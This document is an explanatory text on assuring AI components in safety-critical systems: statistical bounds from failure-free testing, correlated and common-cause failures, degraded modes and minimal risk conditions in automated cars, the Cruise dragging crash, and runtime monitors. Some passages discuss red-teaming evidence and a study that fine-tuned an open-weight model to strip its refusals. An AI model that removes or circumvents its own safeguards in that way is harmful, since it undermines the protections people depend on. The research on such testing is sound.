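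This is the rule of three, which medical researchers use when a side effect they are looking for never appears in a drug trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. After 3,000 boardings without a miss, the operator can claim a miss rate below one in 1,000. To claim a rate below one in a million, it needs about three million such boardings.

The true miss rate may be far lower than the bound. The bound also depends on how carefully the testers looked. A train operator that counts only passengers' complaints may record zero misses even if its detector is bad. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises researchers who find no side effects to ask how thorough their detection methods were, how many patients they followed, and for how long.

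The trials must also be independent, and repeated trials on the same people often aren't. *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* covers three clinical trials in which children could receive a dental varnish several times. No child had a harmful reaction related to the trial, but a child who tolerates one application will probably tolerate the next. With no reactions to study, the researchers couldn't measure how correlated each child's outcomes were, so they calculated the bound for correlations of 0, 0.5 and 1.

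The same adjustment makes a large difference at the train door. Suppose, for illustration, that the 3,000 boardings came from 100 commuters who boarded 30 times each. If the boardings are independent, the bound is 0.1%. If the detector either always or never misses a given commuter, the operator has effectively tested only 100 cases, and the bound rises to 3%. If outcomes for the same commuter have a correlation of 0.5, a standard correction divides the number of boardings by 1 + (30 − 1) × 0.5 = 15.5, which gives a bound of 1.55%.

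Even with independent trials, testing alone can't show that catastrophic failures are as rare as aviation requires. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that a billion hours of testing would take one system about 115,000 years, and that a thousand copies running at once would still need more than a century. Aircraft software can still be certified because engineers also examine how it works. If that examination leaves them 95% confident that the software has no faults, then *n* hours without a failure justify expecting about 10*n* more. For example, 10,000 hours of testing without a failure could support 100,000 hours of service in the first year, and experience from that year could support the next. Without any such knowledge of the software, *n* hours without a failure give only even odds of another *n*. Engineers can't yet understand a neural network well enough to start with 95% confidence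 that it has no faults.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies similar reasoning to red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful outputs from a model. Suppose testers want to know whether a model produces a certain harm at a given rate or at half that rate, and they see no harm in 520 prompts, the size of a well-known benchmark. The table shows how much this result should lower the odds that the model has the higher rate.

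| Higher rate | Lower rate | Odds of the higher rate after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 | 7% of what they were |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 77% of what they were |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 99.7% of what they were |

A clean result is therefore strong evidence about common harms but almost worthless for rare ones. Even a clean result on 100,000 prompts can't halve the odds of the higher rate against the lower one if the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur argues that for harms this rare, developers should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

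### Several looks at the same passenger

Designers often try to make up for an unreliable detector by giving it several looks. Suppose that a detector misses a passenger in 10% of video frames, and the system decides that she is there if at least three frames out of five detect her. The system then misses her only if three or more frames do. If the misses are independent, the probability of this is

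10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00856

If the detector's misses were independent across the five frames, the system's miss rate would be about 0.86%, nearly 12 times lower than the detector's 10%. But the frames are taken within a second and show the same passenger in the same coat and light. If the detector misses her in all five whenever it misses her in one, the extra frames don't help and the system's miss rate is also 10%.

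Real detectors probably fall in between. Suppose the detector always misses 5% of passengers and misses the rest in about 5.3% of frames. Its average miss rate is still 10% per frame, but the system now misses 5.1% of passengers. Almost all of these are people the detector never detects, however many frames are added.

### Redundant channels and shared causes

Redundancy, the use of more parts than a task needs, has the same problem. Suppose two channels do the same job, and each fails once in 1,000 demands. The system fails only if both do, which happens once in a million demands if their failures are independent. But if 10% of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a power cut, those shared causes alone make both fail once in 10,000 demands (0.1 × 0.001). The independent failures add (0.9 × 0.001)², which is less than one in a million.

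| Share of failures with a common cause | How often both channels fail |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | About 1 in 91,000 |
| 10% | About 1 in 9,900 |
| All | 1 in 1,000 |

Even if only 1% of a channel's failures have a cause shared with the other channel, the pair is about 11 times as likely to fail as a calculation assuming independence would give. A third channel would barely help if the same causes disabled it too. Designers therefore need good evidence about the shared fraction, but joint failures are usually too rare for them to measure it directly.

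Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's circular *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), designers should assume that more failures will follow the first on the same flight, unless they show that the combination is extremely improbable.

### What diversity can and can't buy

Engineers try to reduce the shared fraction through diversity, which means making the channels different. Each kind of diversity removes some shared causes. A pressure sensor still works when glare blinds the camera. A second vision model trained on separately collected pictures may recognize wheelchair users even if the first model's training data included none. A different method, such as a hand-written rule, is less likely to rely on the same misleading background. But two models with different training still fail together if the camera they share has a dirty lens.

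Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that diverse systems are generally more reliable than single ones, and they cite evidence that groups of perception models outperform their members. But engineers can't easily show how much diversity helps in a particular system. They can look for signs that failures are linked and, if they find none, gain modest confidence that the failures are independent. Proving independence at very low failure rates would take as much testing as proving safety directly.

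There is also little reason to expect models to fail completely independently, because some situations are difficult for all of them. In one San Francisco accident, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian, who landed beneath a self-driving Cruise taxi. The taxi dragged the pedestrian several yards. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any set of test cases would have included this situation.

A system can also lose the benefit of having different channels if it combines them badly. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across its path. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, and it first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. But its software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, so it never correctly predicted her path. Bloomfield and Rushby call this a particularly poor method of combining sensors and say that newer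 cars use better methods, though nobody yet knows how to guarantee their behavior.

For these reasons, they recommend diversity mainly as a way to reduce how often a system needs its last line of defense. In nuclear plants, for example, a limitation system steps in before conditions become dangerous, so the plant rarely needs an emergency shutdown, but the safety case depends on the shutdown system. This approach lets designers benefit from diversity without proving that the channels fail independently. The extra channels still have drawbacks, which designers must weigh against the protection they add.

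### From a fault tree to a sign detector

Pai's study of an aircraft emergency braking system shows how much can depend on the independence assumption. As the aircraft taxis, a forward-facing camera films the route and a neural network scans the footage for No Entry signs. When the system confirms a sign, it warns the crew. It can also apply the brakes, but the study leaves that function out. The pilots are still responsible for spotting signs, so the safety assessment treats a faulty warning as a minor failure.

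The study starts with the limit for minor failures, one in 1,000 flight hours, and uses a fault tree to divide it among the parts that could cause a faulty warning. The sign detector's share is 2 × 10⁻⁴, or one missed sign in 5,000 taxi operations.

The detector examines 12 frames and confirms a sign if at least six of them contain a detection. It fails if seven or more frames miss the sign. If each frame misses with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability of failure is the sum, for *i* from 7 to 12, of

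C(12, *i*) × *p*ⁱ × (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ

where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* frames out of 12. The result meets the target as long as *p* is below about 12.4%, and Pai sets the requirement at 10% to leave a margin. At 10%, the sum is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the limit. On this model, a network that misses one frame in ten is good enough for a system that may miss only one sign in 5,000.

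Pai acknowledges that the frames are not independent, since they are consecutive pictures of the same scene. In the best case, the network is right about every frame and the system always confirms the sign, while in the worst case the network is consistently wrong and the system never confirms it. Pai argues the calculation is still valid for setting requirements, because random behavior lies between these extremes. Engineers must then test the finished detector on realistic sequences, without assuming independence.

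Most of the assurance has to come from that verification. A network might miss every frame of one sign in ten and no frames of the others. Its miss rate would be 10% per frame, which meets Pai's requirement for single frames, but the system would miss 10% of signs, 500 times the limit of one in 5,000. Engineers would discover this only by testing whole encounters with signs. By the rule of three, they would need about 15,000 independent encounters without a failure to support the one-in-5,000 limit. Pai also calculates that a test needs at least 26,393 independent images to measure the error rate per frame closely enough, but engineers cannot tell from single images, however many they test, whether the misses cluster on particular signs.

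The study also makes the simplifying assumptions that the camera works, the data reaches the network uncorrupted, and nothing else in view looks like a No Entry sign. Pai leaves out false detections as well, and says this makes the requirements more optimistic than they should be.

### Worst groups, worst inputs and proofs

One way to find clustered errors is to measure a model's error rate separately for each group of cases. The highest rate is the worst-group error. The National Academies want a separate team to measure the error rate in each scenario that developers define for training.

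These measurements require much more data than an average does. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule of three also applies to subgroups. If the 3,000 boardings without a miss included 60 by wheelchair users, the bound for that group is 3/60, or 5%, compared with 0.1% for all passengers. Worst-group error also doesn't cover groups that nobody defined, and it is still an average within each group. The detector could have a low error rate for wheelchair users overall and still always miss one type of wheelchair.

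Adversarial testing looks for individual inputs that make a model fail, often by using an algorithm to find harmful changes to a picture. Any failure it finds proves that the worst case is at least that bad, but if it finds none, a better search might still find one. The National Academies report that on RobustBench, a well-established benchmark for such attacks, researchers had not raised accuracy under attack much above 70%. Accuracy may be even lower against attacks that the benchmark doesn't include.

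A failed attack is evidence of safety only to the extent that the attack is more likely to succeed on a dangerous model than on an acceptable one. In Kaur's illustrative example, a test provokes harm 90% of the time from a dangerous model and 10% of the time from an acceptable one, so one failed attempt makes the dangerous model nine times less likely relative to the acceptable one. With fixed prompts that provoke harm at rates of one in 1,000 and one in 2,000 from the two models, it would take about 4,400 harmless responses to provide the same evidence. If the test also succeeded 90% of the time against the acceptable model, a failed attempt would provide no evidence about which model was being tested. Kaur therefore considers an attack's success rate a poor measure of its value as evidence.

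Only formal methods, which use mathematical proof, can give a true upper bound. For example, they can prove that a model's answer won't change if a picture is altered by less than a certain amount. According to the National Academies, these proofs cover only very restricted kinds of attack, and the methods don't scale to large neural networks. Bloomfield and Rushby add that engineers ultimately care about whether a model perceives the world accurately, not whether its answers are stable. A door detector that outputs "clear" for every picture would pass a stability proof even though it can't tell whether a door is clear.

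### The worst case for an open-weight model

When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), other people can modify the model, and the developer can't take it back. The worst case then includes what those people might turn the model into. A determined attacker can remove a model's refusals, yet developers have often estimated the harm from such releases by checking how often the published version refused dangerous requests.

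Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to estimate this worst case in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They played an attacker who had technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing power but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They tried to make gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared the result with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with three leading open-weight models of the time, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

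The modified model performed worse overall than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" risk threshold in both fields. On biology tests, the modified model matched or slightly outperformed the open-weight models. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little to the biological capabilities already available but would not substantially advance them. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the original model.

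The researchers did not modify the other open-weight models as they had modified gpt-oss, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with those models. The true difference between gpt-oss and its rivals may therefore have been smaller than it appeared. The worst-case estimate for gpt-oss could also be too low, because another team might find a better way to modify it. Most of the biology tests were harmless stand-ins for the dangerous tasks. The study estimated what an attacker could gain, but not how likely anyone was to try. This made sense for a decision that OpenAI couldn't reverse, but the results don't provide a probability of harm.

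### Whether a failure probability means anything

Engineers disagree about whether to assign failure probabilities to learned models. Khlaaf objects to fault trees because software fails systematically, and treating its failures as random makes it harder to find the design flaws that cause them. The same objection applies to failure probabilities for learned models. In line with this view, aviation guidelines for conventional software have long avoided failure probabilities and instead required a more rigorous development process where a failure would do more harm.

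Pai accepts that a trained network is deterministic but argues that it can still have a failure probability, because its inputs vary. Each picture has some probability of occurring, and the probabilities of all the pictures the network gets wrong add up to its long-run fraction of wrong answers. Pai therefore includes the sign detector's errors in a fault tree, which the recommended practice reserves for hardware failures.

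Pai's definition is sound, but the probability it gives depends on both the network and its surroundings. Like average accuracy, it can change while the network stays the same, for example when an airport introduces a new sign design. Pai recognizes this and restricts the probability to a period when the mix of inputs is stable. Kaur similarly points out that a language model's measured rate of harm changes with the testers' prompts and scoring rules.

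Khlaaf's objection is strongest against treating a failure probability as a fixed property of the model. It doesn't rule out every use of likelihood, and Khlaaf's own example includes a likelihood rating. A failure probability is useful if engineers state which inputs and time period it covers, and if they can test the claimed rate.

Bloomfield and Rushby think a rate of about one in 1,000 is potentially testable, though testing it would still be very demanding. The engineers would have to draw test cases at random from an accurate picture of real use, reproduce the real environment and judge every result correctly. For the train door, they would have to film ordinary boardings in all the conditions the train will run in and have somebody check whether each doorway was really clear.

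## Choosing what the system should do when it cannot work normally

Designers have to decide in advance what even a well-protected system will do when it loses a part or can no longer rely on one. If a driverless train's door camera fails at a station, the train may simply be able to stay at the platform until a member of staff has checked the door. A driverless car on a highway has no similarly safe place to wait, and its software may have about a second to react, so designers have to work out its degraded mode beforehand.

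### What a degraded mode should specify

A usable specification covers at least six questions. The table gives the answers for a car that loses its lidar and has to continue with its other sensors. The numbers are illustrative, and the speed is calculated below.

| Question | Answer for the car without lidar |
|---|---|
| What can the system still do? | Drive at up to 46 km/h without overtaking |
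| What triggers the mode? | No valid lidar data for 0.2 seconds |
| How quickly must the system enter it? | Start braking within 1 second of the failure and reach 46 km/h within 4 seconds |
| How long may the mode last? | 10 minutes, or until the next exit on a highway; then the car parks |
| Whom must the system inform? | The passengers, a remote operator and, through the hazard lights, other drivers |
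| What evidence permits a return to normal? | The lidar passes a self-test and agrees with the cameras for 60 seconds, and the operator confirms |

*Physical AI* (2026), a monograph by a team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, suggests that besides slowing down, a robot could reduce its function by working in a smaller area, giving up tasks that involve a lot of contact, accepting closer human supervision or handing control to a simpler program. It recommends that the robot's onboard controller keep a list of states, such as "execution", "constrained execution" and "fault", and the movements it allows in each. The controller would then block a learned model's command to keep gripping an object if the force is over the limit. The model shouldn't set its own permissions because it may be the part that has failed.

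A dead sensor makes a clear trigger. A drop in the model's confidence can serve as one too, but it is harder to measure.

The time limit is easy to forget because a car in a degraded mode may seem to be driving normally. Suppose a car can drive with either cameras or lidar, and its cameras fail once in 10,000 hours. If it continues for 10 minutes after losing the lidar, the chance that the cameras also fail in that time is about one in 60,000. If it continues for eight hours, the chance is one in 1,250. The same reasoning applies when a fault doesn't affect performance at all. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, give the example of a car that has lost its backup power supply, and find that current regulations don't specify how to handle such partial failures.

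Returning to normal should be slower and harder than entering the degraded mode. A lidar with a loose connector may work again for a few seconds at a time, and a car that sped up whenever the data came back would keep changing speed. *Physical AI* calls for evidence that the original problem has gone away before the system returns to normal. Some automotive textbooks that Stolte and colleagues reviewed go further and require fail-safe systems to stay in the safe state until somebody takes an additional step, such as an external reset.

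### Slowing down instead of stopping

A car should be able to stop within the distance its sensors cover. If it travels at speed *v*, takes a time *t* to react and then brakes with deceleration *a*, it needs a distance of *v·t* to react and *v*²/(2*a*) to brake. With a detection range *d*, the condition is

*v·t* + *v*²/(2*a*) ≤ *d*

and the highest speed that satisfies it is

*v* = *a*(√(*t*² + 2*d*/*a*) − *t*)

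A car that loses a sensor can often slow down instead of stopping. With a reaction time of 1 second and fairly gentle braking at 3 m/s², a car can stop within a sensor range of 100 m if it travels at no more than 21.7 m/s, or about 78 km/h. If the lidar fails and the other sensors reach only 40 m, the limit falls to 12.8 m/s, or about 46 km/h. The range has fallen by 60% but the speed limit by only 41%, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. Even a range of 15 m would allow 25 km/h, enough to reach a parking space.

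The speed limit also depends on the road surface. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 1.5 m/s², a sensor range of 40 m allows about 34 km/h. A specification for "lidar failed" must either set one speed for the worst surface the car may meet or set a different speed for each surface.

The same arithmetic shows how quickly the car must change modes. When the lidar fails, the car is still moving at 78 km/h and can see only 40 m ahead, too short a distance to stop in. But the lidar has just scanned the first 100 m. If the car starts braking within its 1-second reaction time, it slows to 46 km/h after about 73 m, and until then it could still stop within the scanned stretch. If the software takes one second longer to notice the failure, the car could hit a stationary obstacle just beyond the 100 m mark at about 40 km/h, unless it brakes harder. The reaction time in the formula must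 therefore include the time it takes to detect the fault. The formula also assumes that obstacles stay where they are, so it does not account for a child who runs into the road after the last scan.

Engineers have proposed treating such a mode as a smaller operational design domain. Kröger and Brettin describe one proposal in which a vehicle that has lost some capability may drive only in a restricted version of its usual conditions. The restriction has to cover the type of road as well as the speed. A car doing 46 km/h is barely noticeable in a city but is a hazard to the traffic behind it on a highway, and the stopping-distance formula does not account for this hazard.

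### When stopping is itself dangerous

If the car can't continue even slowly, the standard response for automated vehicles is to stop. In *When Stopping Fails*, Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) describe safety frameworks that remain focused on avoiding collisions and on slowing or stopping when the system is uncertain. They accept that this reduces the immediate risk of a crash. Whether it reduces the overall risk depends on what the system is doing at the time.

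A robot arm that stops while lifting a heavy load leaves the load in the air, and a walking robot that freezes in mid-step may fall over. *Physical AI* says such a robot may need to secure the object, reduce stored energy or reach a stable position before it stops. Its degraded mode is then a short sequence of actions, and the robot must keep enough power, sensing and control to complete them.

An aircraft can't stop in flight, so its flight controls have to keep working after a fault until it lands. This means they must be fail-operational or at least fail-degraded. Other parts can switch off, including the neural network that detects No Entry signs during taxiing, provided that the pilots know it is off and keep looking for signs themselves.

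For a car, the danger of stopping comes mainly from other traffic. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, describe an earlier simulation in which a remotely driven car, followed by another vehicle, loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line. They varied how hard the car braked and how quickly the driver behind reacted. They concluded that, under their assumptions, this fallback could be considered unsafe.

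Brettin and colleagues also describe a case where no good fallback remains. An automated car reaches a construction site that it can't handle alone, so a remote operator guides it through. Halfway through, the connection fails, so the operator can no longer steer, and the automated system is outside the conditions it was built for. The car might hit a worker, or brake so hard that the vehicle behind runs into it. They propose that a vehicle should go only where a dedicated onboard system can still bring it to an adequate stop, even when a remote operator is driving.

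### The Cruise crash of October 2, 2023

The dragging accident in San Francisco shows how a maneuver designed to make a car safer can make it more dangerous. Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) reconstructs the accident from the report of an external investigation that Cruise commissioned. Parts of the report are redacted, and Koopman recommends assuming that it shows the company in the best possible light.

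The Cruise robotaxi, with nobody on board, was waiting at a red light beside a human-driven Nissan. After the light turned green, a woman walked into the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection, against her signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane first. During the 2.6 seconds she was in it, the robotaxi sped up from 5.5 to about 13.5 mph (9 to 22 km/h), because a learned model predicted that she would be out of the way in time. She then stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her path, and the Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph (35 km/h). The paths the robotaxi predicted for the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but its software didn't check for collisions between other road users.

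After the Nissan hit her, the woman ended up in the robotaxi's lane, 0.78 seconds before the second impact. The robotaxi could have avoided hitting her by braking immediately. By then the software had mostly lost track of her. It still detected something in the road, treated it as a possible person and braked hard, but about half a second too late. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), ran over her with its left front wheel and stopped with her underneath.

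The software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, partly because the car's own body blocked the lidar's view of the woman. The robotaxi was programmed to respond to a side impact by pulling out of the lane and reaching a minimal risk condition. It requested remote help but didn't wait for it. About 0.05 seconds after stopping, it began to pull over and dragged her 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h).

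Her body resisted the car's movement so strongly that a front wheel spun. The software detected the wheel slip but not its cause, entered a degraded mode and gradually stopped the car, with a rear tire on her legs. Otherwise the maneuver might have continued for up to 100 feet (30 m). Her legs had been visible to a side camera throughout. She survived with severe injuries.

The robotaxi therefore had two safety responses. Pulling over hurt her, while the response to wheel slip limited the harm. Pulling over was safe only if the software had interpreted the collision correctly, which depended on the same perception system that had just lost track of her. The wheel-slip response depended only on detecting that the car wasn't moving properly. This is a good reason to make a fallback depend on as few of the AI component's conclusions as possible. The investigators reported no hardware or software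 failure, so a fallback triggered only by a component failure would not have helped.

*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) mainly argues that, after such a crash, a vehicle shouldn't move until it is certain where everyone nearby is, including anyone who might be underneath. Koopman considers a brief wait for remote staff justified even if it blocks traffic. In this case, remote staff had video and sound from the car within five seconds of the impact, but the dragging had already begun. Cruise had faced months of complaints about robotaxis blocking streets, and Koopman suggests that this may be why it programmed the car to pull over immediately. The only reason given in the investigators' report is that Cruise wanted the car to reach a minimal risk condition.

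The crash also shows why a specification should state whom to inform. The remote staff, contractors in Arizona, seem to have known about the dragging almost at once, but Cruise's crisis team worked it out only early the next morning. Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors ever called emergency services. A bystander called two minutes after the crash. Cruise then failed to draw regulators' attention to the dragging, and California suspended the company's permits on October 24.

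### Whether a minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard

Koopman points out that a minimal risk condition, despite its name, need not be the safest state available. The term comes from J3016, in which the engineering body SAE International defines the levels of driving automation. At level 3, a human must be ready to take over when the system can't continue, while at level 4 the system must reach a minimal risk condition by itself.

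People disagree about whether stopping in a lane of moving traffic is good enough. Under J3016, the minimal risk condition can vary with the type and extent of the system's failure and with the surroundings. *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) also accepts that a car may have achieved this condition when it stops in its own path. A stop that looks the same from outside can instead be a "failure mitigation strategy", if the automated system has lost its power or computing and can do nothing better.

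In a 2022 essay for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, law professor Bryant Walker Smith argued for a minimum standard for automated cars. He wants to separate the *attainable* condition, which is the best the car can manage given all its limitations, from the *expected* condition, which is what a working automated system could achieve in the same vehicle and surroundings. The expected condition would require the car to stop outside the traffic lanes unless the rest of the vehicle or the surroundings make this impossible.

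| Event | Attainable condition | Expected condition |
|---|---|---|
| The driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic | Stop in the lane | Stop in the lane |
| A blizzard or a crash blocks a narrow road | Stop in the lane | Stop in the lane |
| A collision with a deer destroys critical sensors | Stop in the lane | Stop on the shoulder |

After hitting the deer, the car still does the best it can, but Smith would count the stop as a failure of the automated system. He adds that such a failure may be acceptable and doesn't necessarily mean the system is badly designed.

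His main argument is that the definition of level 4 is circular unless it sets a minimum standard for the minimal risk condition. If that condition is whatever state the system can reach, then every system that reliably stops is level 4. Level 3 would disappear, although its standard example has long been a car that stops in its lane when the human doesn't respond. A minimum standard would also prevent a developer from lowering the requirement by leaving out a backup. A car with no spare power supply would still have to reach the shoulder after a power failure, and would not meet the standard if it couldn't.

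One big disadvantage, Smith acknowledges, is that nobody can draw a clear line between the automated system and the rest of the vehicle. A brake actuator, for example, could belong to either, and its failure excuses a stop in the lane only if it counts as part of the rest of the vehicle. But J3016 already relies on a similar line, so the proposal doesn't introduce the problem.

The Cruise crash suggests that a developer under pressure to get its cars to the shoulder may also program them to move when they should stay still. Smith's definition allows for staying still, because a person trapped under the car is a feature of the surroundings that rules out moving. But the robotaxi had not detected her there. A floor therefore works only if cars also follow Koopman's rule about waiting after a collision.

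Smith returned to the subject in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, after Waymo robotaxis stopped in traffic lanes during a San Francisco blackout. He wrote that he had been asking for a minimum requirement in J3016 for four years. He thought a car that pauses in an active lane where a human driver wouldn't is arguably level 3. He also expected the term "minimal risk condition" to change to "mitigated risk condition", which he called unfortunate. The new term no longer implies that the risk is as low as possible, but it doesn't specify how low the risk must be.

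International rules have since adopted the new wording. In May 2026, an amendment to the draft of UN Regulation No. 185 on automated driving systems replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition", and a UN forum on vehicle regulation approved the regulation in June, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks such rules. *ADS* (2026), SAE's April proposal to revise the reporting requirements, noted a gap in the draft that bears on Smith's concern. The draft didn't define an unsafe stopping location or require manufacturers to report a car that reached the mitigated risk condition in one, so a car that stopped just past a blind bend might never appear in the reports.

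The rules do include a more general requirement that manufacturers show their systems pose no unreasonable risk and monitor them after deployment (UN News, 2026). A regulator could use this requirement to challenge a design that often stops in live lanes. But without a defined minimum standard, the regulator would have to argue each case on its merits.

### Leaving the minimal risk condition

Once the car has stopped, someone has to decide what it does next. Kröger and Brettin found that most research ends when the vehicle comes to rest, and that regulations give little detail about what follows. Under EU rules, a fully automated vehicle may leave this stopped state only after its self-checks or an operator have confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone. Under an ISO standard, resuming operation always requires human interaction with the system. Neither requirement helps much if the cause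 is still present and the car is in a dangerous place.

Kröger and Brettin list nearly 30 reasons a car might stop, from a failed power supply and flash ice to passengers who interfere with the driving. The reason affects what a remote operator can do. If the car stopped because of heavy rain that has since ended, it may be able to rejoin traffic. If a component has failed, the operator can leave the car where it is or move it slowly to a better place, which engineers call limping.

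When a car malfunctions in a highway lane, there is a strong reason to move it to the shoulder, but the attempt can make matters worse. The operator's connection may drop halfway, the fault may make the car swerve into a faster lane, or the movement may confuse drivers who expected the car to stay still. Once the car is on the shoulder, the operator usually has more time. Even if the car starts working again, staying there may be safer than accelerating back into fast traffic, though the shoulder can become more dangerous as traffic changes.

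The study explored five of the reasons in two brainstorming sessions with at most eight participants, using trees of yes-or-no questions that an operator would face. In most cases the car could stop as planned, but in some it would have kept driving in breach of traffic rules or its own design limits. The trees show how many things an operator may have to find out, often through the sensors of a car that stopped because something was wrong with it. Their risk levels are illustrative, so the study doesn't show which option is safest.

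Sometimes leaving the car where it is and moving it are both too dangerous. Kröger and Brettin suggest preventing this by restricting where the car may drive. If the only stop available on a road would be too risky, the car should stay off that road, even if it can drive there well when nothing is wrong.

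## Detecting that the AI component can no longer be relied on

A car's software can easily detect that a lidar sensor has stopped working, but a model that checks whether a doorway is clear gives the same "clear" output when it overlooks a wheelchair user as when the doorway is empty. Designers therefore add a monitor, which decides whether the system may keep acting on the AI component's output. The monitor usually can't check directly whether that output is correct, so it has to use indirect signals. As *Planning for Mistakes* points out, if another part of the system could easily tell when a prediction was wrong, the system might not need the model at all.

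### What a monitor can read

| Signal | What it reads | What it misses | When it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input checks | Brightness, blur, position and other measurable conditions | Errors in ordinary conditions | Before the model runs |
| Out-of-distribution detection | How much the input differs from the training data | Errors on familiar-looking inputs | Before the model runs, or after a batch of inputs |
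| Calibrated confidence | The model's own score for its answer | Confident errors | With the answer |
| Disagreement between models | Whether several models give different answers | Errors that the models share | When the slowest model has answered |
| Plausibility of outputs | The size, position and continuity of what the model reports | Wrong answers that look normal | With the answer, or a few frames later |
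| Independent sensing of effects | What physically happens, through a separate sensor | Effects too small for the sensor, such as a coat in a door | After the system has acted |

Engineers can write most input checks as explicit rules, such as not relying on the door model when the picture is too dark. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) explain in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that this makes it possible to verify and certify the checks.

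Out-of-distribution detection compares an input with the training data instead of with a written rule. Simple statistics such as brightness can reveal fog, which changes how a scene looks. Detecting a unicyclist on the track, which changes what the scene contains, requires interpreting the picture, and the model may be failing at that same task. Unfamiliarity is also an imperfect sign of error, because models get some unfamiliar inputs right and some familiar ones wrong.

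When two models disagree about whether a doorway is clear, one of them must be wrong, but the monitor can't identify which. *Planning for Mistakes* suggests running three detectors and using the median or the worst-case answer. For a train door, the worst-case rule treats the doorway as occupied if any detector reports somebody. But the detector with the most false alarms can then delay the train.

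A plausibility check looks for outputs that make no physical sense, such as a passenger who vanishes between two frames. In the 2018 Uber crash, such a check could have treated the software's repeated reclassification of the woman as a warning.

Independent sensing is the basis of the doer-checker pattern, in which one component (the doer) acts and another (the checker) monitors the result and can step in. In an example from *Planning for Mistakes*, a learned model controls a train's speed and a gyro sensor measures how far the train leans in a curve. If it leans dangerously, a safety controller brakes. The controller never examines the model's commands, so it works regardless of why the model set that speed. But the pattern works only if a measurable effect comes before the harm. A train leans before it tips over, whereas the Cruise robotaxi's wheels slipped only once it was already dragging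 the woman.

### Three monitors on a runway detector

Dario and colleagues tested three monitors on a model that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. The first checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the approved approach. The second checked whether the picture's brightness, saturation, number of edges and entropy (a measure of how varied its pixels are) were within the range of the training data. The third compared the model's internal values with those it had produced for correct detections.

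The researchers tested the model on 2,212 synthetic pictures of 79 runways that were not in the training data. The model was wrong on 20.2% of them by a strict standard for locating the runway. The first and third columns of results below are calculated from the paper's figures.

| Monitor | Pictures rejected | Correct answers rejected (share of all pictures) | Model's errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
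| Position and angle | 20.5% | 15.9% | 23% |
| Picture statistics | 19.1% | 15.0% | 20% |
| Internal values | 10.6% | 6.6% | 20% |
| All three | 40.8% | 31.1% | 48% |

Together the monitors rejected 40.8% of the pictures and caught about half of the errors. This was only a little better than chance, since rejecting as many pictures at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. Among the pictures that the monitors accepted, the model was still wrong 17.7% of the time, down from 20.2% without them. The monitor of internal values did best, catching nearly twice as many errors as random rejection would have.

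The comparison is a little unfair to the position monitor, which is meant to reject pictures from outside the approved approach even if the model gets them right. The researchers also chose simple monitors to illustrate each type. Even so, they conclude that with these monitors the system is available too rarely for safety-critical use.

They then degraded the pictures artificially. With even the mildest random noise, the monitor of picture statistics rejected almost every picture, including the 68% that the model got right. With a medium "frosted" blur, the model was wrong on 39% of the pictures, but the same monitor caught only about one in six of those errors. The monitor responds to changes in its four statistics, whether or not those changes affect the model.

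### When to decline to act

Suppose the monitor estimates that the model's next answer is wrong with probability *p*. If the system acts on the answer and an error costs *L*, the expected cost is *pL*. If the system hands over instead, it pays a cost *C* every time. It should therefore hand over when *pL* > *C*, or

*p* > *C*/*L*

Suppose a handover at the train door causes a loss of 5 units, from the delay while somebody checks, and an error causes a loss of 500. The system should then hand over when the probability of error is above 5/500, or 1%. If an error causes a loss of 50,000, the threshold falls to 0.01%, and the system should decline to act even when its answer is 99.9% likely to be right.

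The rule assumes that handing over prevents the error. If the fallback is wrong with probability *q*, the expected loss from handing over is *C* + *qL*, and the threshold rises to *q* + *C*/*L*.

The rule depends on the estimate of *p*, so it fails when the model is overconfident. Suppose the door model reports 99.8% confidence that the doorway is clear. The monitor takes *p* to be 0.2%, which gives an expected cost of 1, so the train closes its doors. If answers with that score are wrong 4% of the time, the expected cost is 20, four times the cost of handing over. A stricter threshold helps only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (2021) notes that deep-learning models can be wrong even at 100% confidence. The monitor would then estimate *p* as zero, which is below any threshold.

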